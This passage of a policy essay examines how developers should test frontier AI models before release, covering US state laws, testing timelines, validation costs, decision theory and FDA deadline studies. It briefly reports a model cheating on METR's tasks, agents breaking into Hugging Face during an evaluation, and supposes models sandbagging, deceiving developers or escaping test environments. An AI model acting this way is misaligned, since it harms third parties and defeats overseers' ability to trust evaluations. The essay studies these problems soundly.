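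A developer would be in a much weaker position if it wrote that it does not assess a risk because no adequate test exists. All three laws define a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a document with no way of assessing one of the main risks hardly fits that definition. New York also requires detail, so a one-line admission would be even riskier there.

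A company that does assess the risk protects itself by being frank about the results. All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A published score with an honest account of its limits would almost certainly qualify for that exemption, while an unqualified claim that the chatbot poses no biological risk, based on a score of 52 and unknown error rates, might not. Testers are a further check, because SB 53 protects employees who assess these risks if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the attorney general.

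The definition of catastrophic risk also affects which evidence is useful, because it excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form without an AI model. A score of 52 does not measure what a novice could find by searching the internet, whereas an uplift trial compares novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. A trial would strengthen the case of a company relying on this exception, but the law does not require one.

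### The veto of SB 1047 and what replaced it

California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, a bill that would have depended more on testing. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a company would have needed some evidence about the risk before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

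In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, offered an alternative through its measures for generating evidence. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed SB 1047, reworked SB 53 the month after the final report came out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) confirms that SB 53 adopted key elements of the report. It did not adopt all of them, and a large developer has to describe how it uses outside evaluators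 but does not have to use any.

SB 53 is therefore meant to produce evidence, and researchers could in principle use that evidence to validate rough tests. They could compare the scores in companies' transparency reports with the incidents that followed. Two features of the law make this difficult:

- The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, together with cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.
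- California's annual reports on incidents will contain only anonymised and combined information. Officials could match an incident to a model's earlier score, but outside researchers could not.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could still replace these laws through *pre-emption*, the power of federal law to displace state law, but attempts to pre-empt state AI rules have failed or stalled so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

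The Trump administration then turned to executive action. A December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws it considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that would treat some state laws as overridden where they conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The administration can also pressure states before they legislate. In February 2026 it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader calling a frontier AI bill "unfixable", and the bill later died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

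Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 proposed overriding state laws for three years. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It is arguable whether the Illinois audits, which are enacted but have not begun, would count as "new". On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one.

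Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They think the states may move faster than Congress. A broad ban on state laws now looks unlikely, since Democrats would have to help pass it. A strong federal law also faces obstacles, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them. A company planning a release in early 2027 would be sensible to assume that the state laws will apply.

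*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a panel held in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that companies need one national standard and that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, replied that states can try different approaches and that a three-year freeze is "a lifetime in AI". For frontier models, Schruers's argument has limited force at present, because the heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million and the state frameworks are nearly identical. However, their deadlines for reporting incidents already differ (15 days versus 72 hours).

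In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments resemble parts of the Illinois law, but no regulator can fine a company for breaking them, so the accord adds no legal deadline for testing.

### When a deadline moves

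US legislators have also delayed or removed requirements. New York's RAISE Act was originally due to take effect 90 days after it became law, in March 2026, but later amendments moved the date to 1 January 2027. Colorado went further in May 2026 and replaced its 2024 AI Act, which covered automated decisions rather than frontier models, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

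How a change like this affects the case for a rough test depends on why the team is building it. Suppose the only reason is that a law will require the test in March, and in February the legislature postpones the duty for nine months. The case for a rough version largely disappears, and the team would do better to use the extra time to validate the test. If the team is instead building the test to help decide whether to release a chatbot on 22 February, the postponement changes nothing, because the company still has to decide by then whether the chatbot is safe.

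In the three states, almost all of the deadline pressure comes from companies' own release schedules, because the laws set dates for documents and audits but not for releases. Proponents of rough tests would therefore make a stronger case by citing release schedules than by citing state law.

However, companies can't safely count on a postponement. In 2026, the EU delayed their duties for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. A team facing an uncertain deadline can start a small uplift trial with its rough questions straight away. This would give it some evidence about what the scores mean if the deadline holds, and a head start on validation if it moves. Whether the trial can finish in time depends on how long it takes to recruit novices, run the experiment and analyse the results.

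## Comparing the time available with the time validation takes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest public record of how long an uplift trial takes. Its novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Outside evaluators often get only about a week with a new model before its release.

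This gap supports the premise that validated tests will not exist when decisions are due. But the problem is smaller than the gap suggests, because a team can validate a test on older models before the new one exists.

### How long outside evaluators get

Companies often do not say how long outside evaluators had access to a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the access periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed, many of them in system cards, the safety documents companies publish with new models. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual figures may be wrong. The evaluators below include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

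| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
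| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Three working days is only enough for the UK institute's lightest automated tests, since its standard round takes one to two weeks. Apollo Research also received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. It declined to offer a rough result instead, and Anthropic released the model by default on 5 February.

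Testing periods were once longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing to days, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Both articles relay the same Financial Times story, so they count as a single piece of evidence. The disclosed testing periods fit that story, but they have ranged from three working days to three weeks since late 2024, with no clear trend. Companies' own staff also test models, often for longer than outsiders do.

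According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outsiders with three weeks or less can find obvious vulnerabilities using standard prompts and existing question sets, but they usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed. The paper identifies no company that has given outsiders more than 20 business days, which the Code of Practice gives as an example of an appropriate period. Longer access causes delay, and if the company keeps changing the model in the meantime, the evaluators may report on a version that nobody releases.

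A familiar test can also take longer than planned. In June 2026, METR ran its standard software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating, so running the tasks was not enough to produce a stable figure.

Evaluators can get more time by starting before the model is finished. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research also wants this kind of access. Visits so far have been short. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, and staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating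 the Hugging Face attack. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can test versions of a model saved during training while training continues, so the tests need not delay a release. Evaluators would then have months to learn how the model behaves. However, the proposal concentrates on risks from companies' internal use of AI, and it would not by itself show whether a chatbot's answers help a novice in a laboratory.

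### How quickly the models change

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

That figure overstates how fast the danger changes. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of lead, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences. For a safety team, its own company's releases matter more than the industry's ranking. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, then versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 after gaps of roughly ten, ten and six weeks. At that pace, a team faces a new decision about every two months, although some releases change little and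 the team can reuse most of the previous assessment.

### How long validation takes

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, out of a maximum of 39, for about 22,600 laboratory hours in total. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 237 days (about 34 weeks) after the first session. That excludes the time needed to design and pilot the study, get ethical approval and recruit participants.

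Participants in the trial's AI group could switch among any models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They gained access to GPT-5 on the 28th of the 39 study days and to Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th. On Epoch AI's index, the lead changed on at least five dates between the first session and the paper, at least four of them after the last session. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models available when the trial began, scores about 147 on the index. GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released two weeks before the paper, scores about 156. That gap is larger than the one between o1 and GPT-5, and it matches the 14 points a year at which Epoch AI finds the frontier has advanced since September 2024. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the day after the paper's date.

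Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer tools make fewer errors in biology and users are becoming more practised. Too few people in either group finished the core tasks for the trial to measure the effect precisely. They suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or longer trials, so better trials could take longer than this one did.

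One trial is also far from enough to validate a test. Validating the 100 laboratory questions in the running example required outcomes for twenty models. Hong and colleagues' participants used a mixture of models, so the trial's results cannot be used to calculate sensitivity or specificity for any question set. Twenty separate trials of the same size would need 3,060 participants.

Suppose a well-funded institute runs four trials at a time, with 612 participants in each round, and starts each round as soon as the laboratory is free. Five rounds take 40 weeks. Analysing and publishing the last round takes another 26 weeks if it goes no faster than before, bringing the total to 66 weeks, or about 15 months. Three months of preparation makes it about 18 months. If the institute instead analysed and published each round before starting the next, the work would take more than three years.

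#### A benchmark that engineers checked by hand

Software tests are easier to check because the work doesn't require growing cells. SWE-bench, Apollo Research's example of a test with hidden errors, appeared in October 2023. OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, ten months later, in August 2024. In between, at least two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took the lead on Epoch AI's index.

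The checked version then lasted about 18 months. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. All this work concerned only whether the problems were fair. Checking whether a high score predicts what a model can do in a real company, or in the hands of an attacker, is a separate task that takes longer.

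Such a question can stay open for more than a year. In *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024), Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, said in August 2024 that a test could establish whether a model had stored dangerous knowledge, but that nobody knew whether a person could use that knowledge. Hong and colleagues published the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory 18 months later.

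#### Validating a test before the model exists

No one could fit any of this validation into a week, but the chatbot company can do it earlier. It can run trials on older chatbots in 2026 to learn what the scores mean, then apply the error rates to a new one in February 2027. Only the 100 questions have to fit into the release schedule.

It then matters whether error rates from older models still hold for newer ones. They might, if novices who use a chatbot that scores 70 always do better than novices who use one that scores 50. But participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that novices learn laboratory skills largely by watching. A chatbot that could watch through a phone camera and correct someone's technique might help far more than its score on written questions implied, in which case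 the old error rates would be wrong. With only one large public trial, nobody can yet say how quickly such results go out of date.

### The argument from short timelines

Some people would prioritize rough tests even if validation took only a year, because they expect AI to become extremely capable within a few years. They think the most important decisions will come before foundational work produces results, so researchers should build whatever can inform those decisions. Their argument depends on when AI becomes that capable and on whether rough tests are the best use of the remaining time.

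Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months, although METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure the longest task lengths.

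The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

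Neither end of this range deserves full trust. Developers have a commercial interest in appearing close to a breakthrough, while the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Officials planning tests need to estimate when decisions about models will become much more dangerous or no longer be made by humans, so they don't have to choose between the forecasts based on the definition of general intelligence. An automated AI researcher could bring about either change long before AI outperformed professionals in every office job.

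Even someone who is sure that timelines are short could choose a different response. The chatbot company could block detailed help with the laboratory procedure for every user, whatever the model scores. This would protect the public without anyone having to know what a score of 52 means. But legitimate biologists would lose a useful tool, and someone would still have to check whether users can get around the block. That check is easier than an uplift trial because testers can attack the block directly and see at once whether they succeed. Blocking topics would do little about a model that escapes its test environment, so this response suits some risks much better than others.

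Companies could also slow down. Extending outside testing from one week to the Code's 20 business days would delay release by about three weeks if nothing else could proceed in the meantime. Waiting for a trial like Hong and colleagues' would delay it by about 34 weeks, during which rivals would take the lead on Epoch AI's index roughly five times. A company is unlikely to accept that unless its rivals wait too. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could eventually verify whether companies keep commitments to wait. They also suggest that better information on how long current alignment techniques will work could inform decisions about pace.

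### Whether AI can speed up validation

If AI does more research, it may also shorten validation. It would help least with steps whose speed depends on people or cells. In Hong and colleagues' trial, laboratory work took eight of the 34 weeks, and analysis, writing and publication took the other 26. If AI cut those 26 weeks to four, the trial would take 12 weeks, which is still longer than the median lead on Epoch AI's index. The imaginary institute's programme of twenty trials would take about 13 months instead of 18.

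AI assistance could speed up the checking of software problems far more, since much of that work is reading and running code. The field might therefore have well-checked tests of coding and hacking but only rough tests for biological risk.

AI assistance also has to be reliable. METR and Redwood Research had so much material to examine at OpenAI that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI trained on tasks with checkable answers may improve faster at making models more capable than at making them safe. If so, leaving the foundations to future AI systems that do research would be a poor plan, because people would need trustworthy tests to judge their work.

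### When the priority would flip

A simple calculation shows roughly how long a timeline has to be before foundations deserve priority. Suppose a team can do only one of two things. It can spend six weeks building a rough test and use it for every later decision, or it can spend *V* months on a validated test and have nothing to offer until then. Let *r* be the share of a validated test's benefit that the rough one provides. If decisions arrive at a steady rate until some final date *T* months away, the rough test is worth *r* × (*T* − 1.5) and the validated one is worth *T* − *V*. The two are equal when

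*T* = (*V* − 1.5*r*) / (1 − *r*).

The table uses the two estimates for the programme of twenty trials.

| Benefit of the rough test, as a share of the validated one | Validation takes 18 months | Validation takes 13 months, with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Flips at 20 months | Flips at 14 months |
| 30% | Flips at 25 months | Flips at 18 months |
| 50% | Flips at 35 months | Flips at 25 months |

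The team should build the rough test if the time available is below the figure for its case, and the validated test if it is above. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is 15 months from the end of 2026. If decisions stopped mattering then, the rough test would be the better choice in every case except the one where it provides 10% of the benefit and AI speeds up validation. If decisions kept mattering until October 2032, 70 months away, the validated test would be better in every case. The better choice therefore changes somewhere between one and three years, which is shorter than many of the forecasts but longer than the developers' own.

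The calculation leaves out two factors. Validated tests go out of date, which favours rough tests. Models are also likely to become more dangerous over time, which favours validated tests because they are ready for the later, more important decisions. In the extreme case where only the last decision matters, the team should validate whenever it can finish in time, so the threshold drops to 18 months, or 13 with AI help.

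The choice between a rough test and a validated one depends heavily on uncertainty about the final date. Suppose a team thinks that date is either 15 or 70 months away, that validation takes 18 months, and that a rough test provides 30% of the benefit. The rough test is worth about 4 units in the short case and 21 in the long one, while the validated test is worth nothing in the short case and 52 in the long one. Because a longer future contains many more decisions, the team would have to be about 89% sure of the short case for the rough test to be the better choice. If each decision in the short case mattered ten times as much, that threshold would fall to about 44%. The argument from short timelines therefore depends on two claims, that powerful AI may come soon and that decisions matter much more if it does.

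All of these figures assume that *r* is positive. If false reassurance makes a rough test worse than no test, no deadline is short enough to justify building it.

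## Working out whether a rough test beats no test

A rough test can do harm if a team trusts the result too much or too little, so having spare time is not enough reason to build one. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of the argument that a free test can never do harm, because a team that learns nothing from it can ignore the result and decide as it would have anyway. His proof is sound, but it applies only to people who know how far to trust the result, and nobody has measured the error rates of a rough test.

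### Why free information should never hurt

The chatbot company can release its model or hold it back. Write *c*(*a*) for the cost of action *a*, and P(*k*) for the probability that a test gives result *k*. E[*c*(*a*) | *k*] is the cost the company expects from action *a* once it has seen result *k*. The lowest cost it can expect is then:

- without a test: min*ₐ* Σ*ₖ* P(*k*) E[*c*(*a*) | *k*]
- with a test: Σ*ₖ* P(*k*) min*ₐ* E[*c*(*a*) | *k*]

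A test lets the company pick the cheapest action for each possible result, instead of one action to cover them all. Whatever the result, that action costs no more than the one the company would have picked without the test, so the average cost over all results cannot be higher. The average is lower only if some possible result would change what the company does. This is the formal basis for Manheim's point that information has no value if nobody acts on it.

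Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back before Good's paper to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Good also assumed that people learn the result for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that the conclusion still holds when they are unsure what they have observed. That covers cases such as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, where the score depended on how the testers treated the model's cheating.

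However, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof takes for granted. Several of its conditions often fail when companies test AI models:

- **The test is free.** Testing uses scarce staff and can delay a release. It can also cause damage directly, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.
- **Running the test does not change the danger.** A company might train its chatbot until it does badly on the 100 questions, which lowers the score and may leave the danger as it was. It might also drop other safeguards because the chatbot passed.
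- **The decision-maker can ignore the result.** A rule that every model scoring below 60 goes on sale takes this freedom away, and so does a chief executive who treats a pass as permission.
- **Nobody with other interests has selected the evidence.** A company could run five tests and report the one its chatbot passed. An official who knows this can allow for it, but an official who doesn't will trust the result too much. A model that deliberately underperforms creates the same problem.
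- **The decision-maker interprets the result correctly.** Good's result concerns the cost that people expect, given what they believe about the test. If they believe it catches 70% of dangerous models when it really catches 40%, they can reason perfectly from that belief and still do worse than they would have done without the test.

### A worked example

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its chatbot is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm in total to everyone affected, and holding back any model loses 5 units of benefits. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. Without a test, releasing the chatbot does 10 units of harm on average and holding it back loses 5 units of benefits, so the company should hold it back.

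The company then asks its 100 questions, which it believes have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. It releases the chatbot after a pass and holds it after a flag.

| The chatbot is | The test | Probability | Cost | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Flags it | 7% | 5 | 0.35 |
| Dangerous | Passes it | 3% | 100 | 3.00 |
| Safe | Flags it | 18% | 5 | 0.90 |
| Safe | Passes it | 72% | 0 | 0.00 |
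| **Total** | | 100% | | **4.25** |

If the company is right about the error rates, following the test result saves an average of 0.75 per model compared with holding every model. A pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 4%, since 3 of every 75 models that pass are dangerous. Releasing a model that has passed costs 4 on average, slightly less than holding it. A flag raises the probability to 28%, so releasing a flagged model would cost far more than holding it.

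Now suppose the true sensitivity is 40% and nobody knows, perhaps because the testers did a poor job of elicitation. A dangerous chatbot then passes 60% of the time, so the chance of releasing one rises from 3% to 6% and the expected cost rises to 7.1. That is better than releasing the chatbot without a test (10) but worse than holding it back (5), which the company would have done if it had no test.

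The company is also unlikely to notice the mistake. A test with 70% sensitivity passes 75% of the company's models, and one with 40% sensitivity passes 78%. The company would need to test hundreds of models to tell the two apart by their pass rates, so it would probably discover the mistake only when someone was harmed.

For any sensitivity *s*, with the other figures unchanged, the cost of obeying the test is

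10(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s* + 0.9 = 10.9 − 9.5*s*.

This equals 5, the cost of holding, when *s* is about 62%. A company that believes *s* is 70% can therefore be wrong by only about eight percentage points.

If the company knows that the sensitivity is 40%, the test does no harm. A pass lowers the probability of danger only to 7.7%, and releasing the chatbot then would carry an expected loss of 7.7, compared with 5 for holding it. The company therefore holds the chatbot whatever the result, as it would have done without a test. Good proved that this protection exists, and the company loses it only by being wrong about the test.

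#### When the error rate is uncertain

For a single decision, the company needs only its average estimate of the test's sensitivity, because the cost falls in a straight line as sensitivity rises. If it thinks 70% and 40% are equally likely, its average is 55%, and it should hold the chatbot even after a pass. It would have to be at least 74% sure of the higher figure to act on a pass. Admitting that it is unsure of the sensitivity is therefore enough to prevent the loss, although the test may then not affect its decision.

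Suppose an uplift trial could show which of the two sensitivities was correct. The company would follow the test if the answer was 70% and hold the chatbot if it was 40%, which would lower the average loss from 5 to about 4.6. Each later decision would bring the same reduction of about 0.4 for as long as the trial's results still applied, which is a reason to validate rough tests even after people have started using them.

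A safety margin can also help. Suppose the company flags any score of 45 or more, which raises sensitivity to 90% and lowers specificity to 50%. It then needlessly holds back half of its safe models, but the expected cost falls from 4.25 to 3.7 because each missed danger adds so much to it.

### How the default decision changes the answer

So far, the test has done worse only in comparisons with holding the model back. If the company would otherwise have released its chatbot, even the test with 40% sensitivity reduces the expected loss from 10 to 7.1. Following the test would be worse than releasing everything only if its sensitivity fell below about 9%.

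The gap widens as the possible harm grows. The table uses the same 10% chance of danger, holding cost of 5 and specificity of 80%.

| Cost of releasing a dangerous model | Sensitivity needed to beat holding every model | Sensitivity needed to beat releasing every model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 62% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 1% |

If releasing a dangerous model counts as a loss of 1,000, a test has to catch almost every dangerous model before a pass can justify a release. Almost any test is better than releasing every model, provided that a flag stops the release. Both sides of the dispute over rough tests may therefore be right, but about different companies. US state laws allow a company to release a model without testing it, so a rough test could only add caution there. A company that has promised to hold a model until it can show that the risk is acceptable might use the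 same test to release one it would otherwise have held back.

The default also affects how long a team can reasonably wait for a better test. Suppose a validated test would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, so that following it has an expected loss of 1.2. Compared with holding, the validated test reduces the loss by 3.8 and the rough test by 0.75, or about 20% as much. Compared with releasing, the reductions are 8.8 and 5.75, so the rough test achieves about 65% as much. If validation takes 18 months, the earlier calculation of when to build the validated test instead gives a threshold of about 22 months when the default is to hold and 49 months when it is to release. If the default is to hold and the rough test's sensitivity is only 40% without the team knowing, following it increases the expected loss by 2.1 per decision, so no timeline is short enough to justify using it.

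#### How sure the company already is

A rough test is also of little use to a company that is already fairly sure whether to release its model. With 70% sensitivity, 80% specificity and the original costs, the result can improve the decision only if the company initially puts the probability of danger between about 1.5% and 12%. Below that range, the company should release the model even if the test flags it, and above that range, it should hold the model even if it passes. The starting probability probably rises as chatbots become more capable, so the 100 questions could lose their value for new models even if their error rates stayed the same.

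Manheim quotes the saying that the most valuable data point is the first one. That is true in the example if the company would otherwise release the chatbot, because the first test saves 5.75 and a second test of the same quality saves a further 1.3. If the company would otherwise hold the chatbot, the first test saves only 0.75 and the second saves 1.3, because one pass barely justifies a release, whereas two passes reduce the probability of danger to about 1.5%. The figures for two tests assume that their errors are independent. Two sets of written questions would probably miss the same dangerous models, so a company that can run two rough tests should make them as different as possible.

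Whether a rough test beats no test therefore depends mainly on what the company would do without one and how well it knows the test's error rate. If it would release the model anyway, even a poor test usually helps. If it would hold the model back, a rough test helps only when the company has good reason to think the test misses few dangers. If the company is overconfident about that, the test can do harm. Real companies' decisions are less clear-cut than this example, and medicine has two records of how officials behaved under similar pressure.

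### Drugs that regulators approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund its reviews, and in return the FDA promises to meet target dates. In 2008 its target was to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months of an application, or six months for priority drugs. No law required it to meet these targets, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

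In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether this speed led to more safety problems. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14% later left the market or received a black-box warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

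The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, so the ratio fell from nearly five to three. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful can change the result noticeably.

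Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with more data. They first checked whether deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. Two months after the deadline, it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

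They then followed 337 drugs after approval, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. The margins of error are wide, and the standard errors imply a range of roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Safety alerts were also more common, but the difference in how often companies discontinued particular forms of a drug was not statistically significant.

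Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the safety problems arise at the end of a review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that deadlines left too little time to consult outside advisers and made them rush the final wording of labels. Drugs that the FDA reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. Carpenter and colleagues had not directly tested whether these end-of-review problems made drugs less safe, and they accepted that deadlines might still have done more good than harm by getting drugs to patients sooner.

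In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the safety finding. They reported several clear errors in the 2012 data and said the analysis had left out obvious confounding factors, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had written to the journal about the 2008 study, so this was partly the agency's side of the argument. That is a reason to check the corrections, but not to dismiss them.

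#### Evidence from informal deadlines

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals around dates that have no legal force, such as the end of the year. In a sample from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. China, Japan and South Korea approved more drugs in the week before Lunar New Year, while the United States and the EU did not. This pattern suggests that officials were finishing pending work before a break.

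Drugs that regulators approved before these informal deadlines later had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drugs approved in December were more complicated than others or that companies timed their applications to get an easier review. They roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but the estimate relies on reports of harm, which are incomplete and more numerous for popular drugs. The researchers also point out that faster approval could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

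There is strong evidence that regulators rush to finish before deadlines, but weaker evidence that this makes drugs less safe. The original 2008 and 2012 findings are in serious doubt, and the later study that supports them used different deadlines and a different, imperfect measure of harm.

#### What applies to AI releases

The FDA had clinical trials for every drug in these studies, whether or not it approved the drug near a deadline, so the studies cannot show whether a rough test beats no test. They concern the step after testing, when people interpret the results and decide what to do. In the earlier calendar for a February 2027 release, the chatbot company had ten business days for that step, including writing the report. If Carpenter and colleagues are right about where quality suffers, a company with a tight schedule should protect this time as carefully as it protects the testing.

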